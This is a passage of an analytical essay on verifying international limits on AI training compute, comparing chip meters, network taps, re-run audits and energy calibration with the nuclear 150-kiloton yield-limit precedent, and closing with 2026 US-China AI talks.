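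*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, which governments could start quickly. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, so both methods should work better against a large project than a small one.

### Counting operations on the chip

A meter built into each chip could measure compute directly, without the need to estimate utilisation. The H100 already contains counters for arithmetic operations and data traffic, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's firmware could interfere with them. They might be good enough for a domestic regulator dealing with cooperative companies.

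Designers have proposed stronger mechanisms for a treaty. One plan scatters thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, but Ansari doubts that circuits this small leave enough room for protection against physical attacks. Another plan puts a separate processor beside the AI chip in a sealed case. The processor monitors everything that goes in and out, and destroys its secret keys if anyone opens the case.

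Neither is ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Most existing chips would need some other form of monitoring during those five and a half to eight years.

These mechanisms offer the closest view of what a chip is doing, so they could also expose the most information. A country that imports chips would have to trust the manufacturer not to leave a backdoor. If the same circuits can stop the chip when its allowance runs out, whoever issues the allowance has power over the importer's economy. Requiring several governments to approve any shutdown might reduce that concern, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

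### Watching the network

In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange intermediate results. A network tap copies this traffic so the verifier can compare it with what the developer declared. Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit some taps to existing data centres, whereas a meter inside the chip usually needs new hardware. Engineers still have to build suitable taps and write software that can recognise a declared workload from its traffic. The traffic can contain the model itself, so both countries would have to inspect the device and make sure only the result of the comparison leaves the site.

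A cruder approach limits the traffic instead of reading it. In one example from Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips could exchange data freely with each other but have only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. The connection could carry text to users but not the data that a normal large training run needs to exchange. This approach also reveals almost nothing about the work, because inspectors need to see only the cables. Scher and Thiergart thought existing equipment would need only minor changes. Ansari also considers external limits feasible in the near term, but he calls limits built into the chips speculative.

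A bandwidth limit set for today's training methods could become too loose as those methods change. Companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, at ordinary internet speeds. In one such run, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and it is unclear whether the methods will scale.

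### Re-running a sample of the work

A developer can also keep records that let a verifier repeat parts of the training. The developer saves the model's parameters at regular intervals and records which data it used next. The verifier picks a segment between two saved points, re-runs the training for that segment and checks that the result is the same. If 5 per cent of the recorded segments are false, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false segment.

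Even an honest re-run of a computation can give slightly different results, because chips may add numbers in a different order, so the verifier has to decide how close a match must be. Re-running also requires the model, the code and the training data, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. The usual proposal is to re-run the computation in a small computing centre that both countries have inspected and neither controls alone. No such centre exists, and Ansari classifies the method as still needing research.

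A successful re-run shows that the declared work is genuine, but the chips may also have done other work. The verifier therefore has to use compute accounting, which means adding up the hours the chips were available, subtracting the hours spent on confirmed work and showing that too little time is left for a violation. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 chips can deliver about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. The verifier has to account for more than 92 per cent of that to rule out a secret run of 10^25 FLOP, and more than 99 per cent to rule out one of 10^24 FLOP.

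A developer could also hide computation by understating the utilisation its declared work achieved. Suppose it says that this work kept all 10,000 chips busy for a year at 30 per cent utilisation, when the same work could have run at 40 per cent. Running it at the higher rate would free a quarter of the year for other work, enough for about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Power meters might reveal the difference, but only if the verifier can estimate how efficiently the declared work could have run and how much power it should have drawn. Baker and colleagues list that estimate as an unsolved research problem.

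## Does the yield-limit precedent carry over to compute limits?

For years the United States and the Soviet Union lived under a numerical limit on a secret activity and disputed each other's compliance. In the end they agreed on measurements that both could accept. A supporter of compute limits could reason from that record as follows:

1. Yield and training compute are each a physical quantity that stands in for something people fear but cannot measure directly.
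2. Outsiders can sense the quantity, or something closely related to it.
3. Joint trials can calibrate what outsiders sense.
4. On-site measurement can settle the remaining doubts without exposing secrets.
5. The limit applies to a distinct event, so everyone knows what to measure.
6. Some error near the limit is tolerable, because a country that cheats repeatedly will probably give itself away.

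These claims were broadly true of large nuclear tests, though the third and fourth held only from 1988. Each has a different problem when applied to AI training.

### A number that stands in for a danger

Negotiators in 1974 limited kilotons because they could not write a treaty limit on what weapon designers learned. Compute limits have a similar origin. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. AI has no comparable test that reveals harmful behaviour before it happens, and methods for examining the inside of a neural network are too immature to convince experts generally. Counting operations avoids this problem because monitors can do it without understanding the model.

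But a correct count proves only that a developer kept to the number. Baker and colleagues say that someone must separately establish whether a rule such as "fewer than X operations" deals with the danger. In the nuclear case that link weakened over time, as missiles became more accurate and designers learned to test at reduced yield. With compute it may weaken much faster, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every h years, then after t years it is

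C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

C₀ is the compute needed at the start. The next table begins with a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP when a cap takes effect. The halving times are illustrative, not measured.

| Halving time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 9.8 × 10^21 |
| 1 year | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| 2 years | 7.1 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 |

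The treaty that set the 150-kiloton limit went unratified for sixteen years. If the compute needed to reach a given AI capability halved every year, it would fall about 65,000-fold over that period.

A treaty could allow for this by lowering the cap. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends updating any threshold so that it keeps covering high-risk development. (Mauricio Baker also led the later study by Baker and colleagues.) He reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them, could adopt new inspection techniques fairly quickly when a majority vote was enough. Changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer, and fewer countries accepted them. So a cap that needed a new treaty for each revision would probably fall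 too slowly.

A lower cap is also harder to check, because a site too small to stand out in satellite images could exceed it within a month. Monitors of nuclear tests had the same difficulty at low yields, but the limit was never lowered from 150 kilotons.

### What outsiders can sense

A training run of 10^25 FLOP uses about as much energy as a 6-kiloton explosion releases, assuming 10,000 chips that draw 10 megawatts in total and run at 40 per cent utilisation. The data centre gives off that energy as heat over the course of a month. The explosion releases its energy in about a microsecond, and a small part of it travels through the Earth to seismic stations in other countries.

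Infrared cameras can detect that heat, and an electricity meter can measure a building's energy use far more accurately than a seismograph can measure yield. But neither can show what the chips were doing. Ansari notes that training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Climate simulations, molecular modelling and financial modelling can also draw high power, so a meter alone cannot distinguish them from training.

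Under the 150-kiloton limit, seismologists could easily tell that a large explosion was a nuclear test and argued only about its size. Monitors of a compute limit would have to establish both the purpose of a computation and its size. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would mistake other work for training. Without that rate, a government cannot calculate how strongly a suspicious reading suggests a violation, as analysts could for a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 190 kilotons.

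Supporters of compute limits can reply that most nuclear treaties are verified mainly by tracking objects, as Baker shows, rather than by sensing a forbidden act from a distance. Countries declare their nuclear material or missiles, and inspectors count, weigh and measure them. At a few missile assembly plants, the United States and the Soviet Union stationed monitors to check anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile.

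Baker sketches a similar system for AI chips. Monitors would put instruments on the machines that make them, watch the factories' exits and purchases, and check data centres by choosing serial numbers at random and asking to see those chips.

Chips are easier to verify than uranium in one respect, because far fewer companies can produce the most advanced ones. But chips are not radioactive, and Baker knows of no AI equivalent to the particles that uranium enrichment centrifuges scatter, which inspectors can find by wiping surfaces.

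Even with such traces, the IAEA had trouble finding hidden sites. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear weapons through secret facilities while under agreements designed for inspecting declared ones. Baker counts four countries where the agency investigated what proved to be undeclared facilities. In three, tips from intelligence agencies mainly or entirely prompted the investigation. In the fourth, Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. A chip registry would probably depend on intelligence agencies in the same way to find a secret cluster of unregistered chips.

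### What a joint training run could calibrate

In 1988 the two governments measured the yield of an explosion at Shagan River with cables, and seismologists could then use its magnitude to calibrate estimates for other tests there. Two countries could attempt something similar by watching a reference training run of known size and recording the energy it used. They would estimate later runs by comparison:

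C = C₀ × E/E₀

C₀ and E₀ are the compute and energy of the reference run, and E is the energy of the later run. If a reference run of 10^24 FLOP uses 690 megawatt-hours, the estimate for a later run on the same cluster that uses 6,900 megawatt-hours would be 10^25 FLOP.

The seismic comparison worked because the mantle beneath Shagan River stayed the same from test to test, and the Soviet Union could not alter it. The owner of a data centre can alter almost everything that determines how many operations it performs per megawatt-hour. New chips or better software would change that number. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could roughly double it, in which case a later run estimated at 10^25 FLOP from its energy use would have used about 2 × 10^25.

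The host could also make the reference run inefficient. If the reference run had 20 per cent utilisation and later runs had 40 per cent, with the chips drawing the same power, every later estimate would be half the true figure. At Shagan River a false declared yield would have had the same effect, but the cable removed that risk by measuring the yield independently. For compute, even an accurate count of the operations in the reference run would not help, because the host would have inflated the energy used per operation.

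A joint run could still be useful. Scher and Thiergart suggest that temporary access to a developer's code would let verifiers match chip measurements to work they know is genuine, and so build better software for recognising training. If one team tried to disguise a run while the other tried to detect it, the two countries could also start to measure the rates of false alarms and missed violations, which are still unknown. They would learn whether visitors can install equipment in a working data centre without disrupting it. But they would have to repeat the trial for new chips and training methods, whereas a few explosions could calibrate a test site for as long as testing continued there.

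### Warhead designs and model weights

A single leak during an inspection of AI compute could give a rival a developer's entire model. Anyone who copies the model's weights, the parameters that training produces, can run it at once if they have enough chips. A country that stole a warhead design would still have to build the warhead, and Baker notes that the hardest step in making nuclear weapons is obtaining suitable uranium or plutonium, while design and assembly are relatively simple.

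Evidence of compliance is also harder to separate from secret information under a compute limit than under a yield limit. Under the 1990 protocol, foreign monitors put their cable in a separate hole and usually recorded only the position of the shock wave. In a data centre, the best evidence of what the chips did would be network traffic and saved parameters, which can contain the model itself.

Arms control negotiators have often found ways to reveal one fact and hide the rest. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside, by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Under the later New START treaty, the host covered the front of an opened missile with soft material so inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design. According to a 1998 IAEA report quoted by Baker, nobody had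 substantiated any unauthorised disclosure of the inspection data the agency had handled since 1970.

Some checks on compute fit this pattern. Without seeing any code, inspectors can count chips, read a power meter or confirm that a cluster has only a slow connection to the outside. These checks put an upper bound on how much computing a site could have done. To show what the site did, verifiers need to examine the work itself, which makes it difficult to keep that work secret.

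Confidential computing might help. Some Nvidia chips already have protected areas that could run only code both countries have approved, without giving either access to the other's data. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

Ansari argues that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard the IAEA applies. That standard is reasonable for a meter, because inspectors who find a broken seal know not to trust the reading and can treat the break as a possible violation. It is less helpful for protecting weights, because inspectors who find a broken seal learn that someone may have taken a model, but they cannot get it back.

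### Splitting a training run

A weapons designer cannot replace a 300-kiloton test with two 150-kiloton tests, but an AI developer can divide a training run. The developer can save the parameters, stop, and continue months later in another building, or train in several places at once.

Scher and Thiergart expect anyone breaking a ban on large runs to split the work across several sites, and say that monitors may therefore have to watch even fairly small data centres. They give the example of sites with about 5,000 chips. Twenty such sites running at 40 per cent utilisation would reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month, though slow connections between them would probably lower the utilisation. Each would draw about 5 megawatts, little enough for a satellite search to miss.

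The 1990 protocol dealt with divided explosions by adding together the yields of those that were close in place and time. A compute treaty would instead need to add up all the operations that contributed to one set of model parameters, wherever and whenever they took place. Outsiders cannot see which operations belong together, so they would need the developer's records.

Nuclear material can also be divided. A country could take a lot of it from a few containers or a little from many, so IAEA inspectors make quick, rough measurements of many containers and precise measurements of a random sample. They usually visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so that they should discover a diversion before the country could finish a weapon.

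The same reasoning would require much more frequent checks on AI, since a cluster of 100,000 chips can reach 10^25 FLOP in three days. An inspector who returns later can count the chips but not the operations they have already performed, whereas a missing kilogram of plutonium would still be missing at the next visit. Unless a meter records computation as it happens, monitors have to reconstruct it from logs that the developer could falsify.

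The length of a training run also helps monitors. A nuclear explosion was over by the time anyone detected it, but even a run on 100,000 chips would take about ten months to reach a cap of 10^27 FLOP. An inspector who became suspicious halfway through could still demand that the run stop.

### When one violation is enough

A single Soviet test at 170 kilotons would not have changed the military balance. The United States could accept some uncertainty near the limit because a useful programme of illegal tests would probably have taken several explosions, each with a new risk of detection.

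Baker's account of a later case shows how much time this could allow. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a class of missiles. The United States accused Russia of a breach about five years after Russia began developing one of them. Russia seems to have needed another two years to finish testing it. Five years after the accusation, it had reportedly deployed fewer than 100, while the Soviet Union had more than fifteen times as many intermediate-range missiles before the treaty. Baker concludes that American monitoring was probably adequate, because it found the breach before Russia gained a substantial strategic advantage.

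Monitors may have less time to catch violations of compute limits, because a developer that completes one illegal run can copy the resulting model and use it as often as its chips allow. Suppose monitors have a 60 per cent chance of detecting any one violation. If the chances are independent, they will catch at least one violation in a series of five about 99 per cent of the time. But if the first illegal model is the one that matters, they will miss it 40 per cent of the time. For the most sensitive nuclear material at declared sites, the IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent, at which inspectors would still miss one violation in every ten to twenty.

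This objection is weaker for small excesses. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is unlikely to be much more dangerous than one trained with 1.0 × 10^25. Governments could therefore tolerate small errors by setting the cap well below the level they fear. If they fear 10^26 FLOP and their estimates have an uncertainty factor of 1.5, they could raise the alarm at any estimate above 6.7 × 10^25. A run of 10^26 would then go undetected only about once in 40 attempts, provided the error was random. A developer that found a reliable way to hide its work would be much more likely to avoid detection.

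A margin like this also shrinks as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a factor of 1.5 would be gone in about seven months. And governments can only set a margin if they know roughly how much compute is dangerous, which is hard to know when nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training.

### Baker and the critics of the analogy

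Baker's study, probably the most detailed published comparison of nuclear and AI verification, reaches a cautiously optimistic conclusion. He finds that the strongest system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty has no known major failure. He argues that, with the right preparations, the main foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has already overcome. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, though the views are his own.

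This optimism is based hardly at all on the yield limit. Baker mentions the dispute over Soviet compliance in one sentence of an appendix, which says only that Reagan accused the Soviet Union before ratification and that the two countries later resolved the concerns. The study relies mostly on inspections of nuclear material and missiles, so it is better support for a chip registry than for estimating a training run's compute from a distance.

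The clean record also covers few serious attempts to cheat. Iran is the only country known to have pursued nuclear weapons while the IAEA had its wider inspection powers there. Under the ratified US-Soviet and US-Russian arms limitation treaties that had their own verification rules, neither side is widely thought to have tried to keep far more strategic weapons than allowed. Baker acknowledges that this leaves the verification systems partly untested, but counts the lack of attempts as some evidence that countries expected to be caught.

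His conclusion depends on researchers developing affordable, secure ways to check chips without exposing what they compute, and on governments setting up a limited verification system that they can strengthen later. Much of the difficulty lies in the first condition. In 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that the technical methods could probably still be circumvented until research made substantial progress. Ansari found in April 2026 that the mechanisms treaties need most are also the least mature. He adds that governments have limited time to develop these mechanisms, which are easiest to introduce while only a few companies make advanced chips.

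Others think the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and summarises the main objections. Kaushik, Sepasspour, and Klyman and Piliero stress that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military equipment. Stewart points out that AI is digital and hard to detect, and Boudreaux and colleagues note that people disagree about its risks.

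Henry Kissinger came to a similar view half a century after he helped set the 150-kiloton limit. According to Fujimoto and Benz, he and Graham Allison wrote in 2023 that AI differs from nuclear weapons in three ways: private companies lead its development, it is digital and can advance in small laboratories, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Kissinger and Allison still recommended that Washington begin talks with China.

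Some of these objections are more damaging to a compute limit than others. The IAEA already inspects private nuclear companies, so the involvement of private business is not new. Large training runs require buildings, power and scarce chips, although the models they produce are digital. Hatz notes that this limits the comparison with uranium, because anyone can copy and release a trained model. The speed of change is a more serious objection because it affects both the level of the cap and the calibration of the instruments.

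Hatz defends the nuclear comparison on other grounds, arguing that it gives researchers concepts for discussing rivalry, shows them which methods failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The comparison can be useful in these ways even if the two technologies aren't closely alike. Arguing from precedent requires a closer similarity, because it means inferring that something will work for AI because it worked for nuclear tests.

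### Where US-China talks stand

The United States and China are discussing AI but have not announced negotiations on a compute limit. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed later that month to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November.

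On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

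Fujimoto and Benz would call these confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than through agreed limits. Bessent did not mention a ceiling on training compute or any right to measure the other country's training runs. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.
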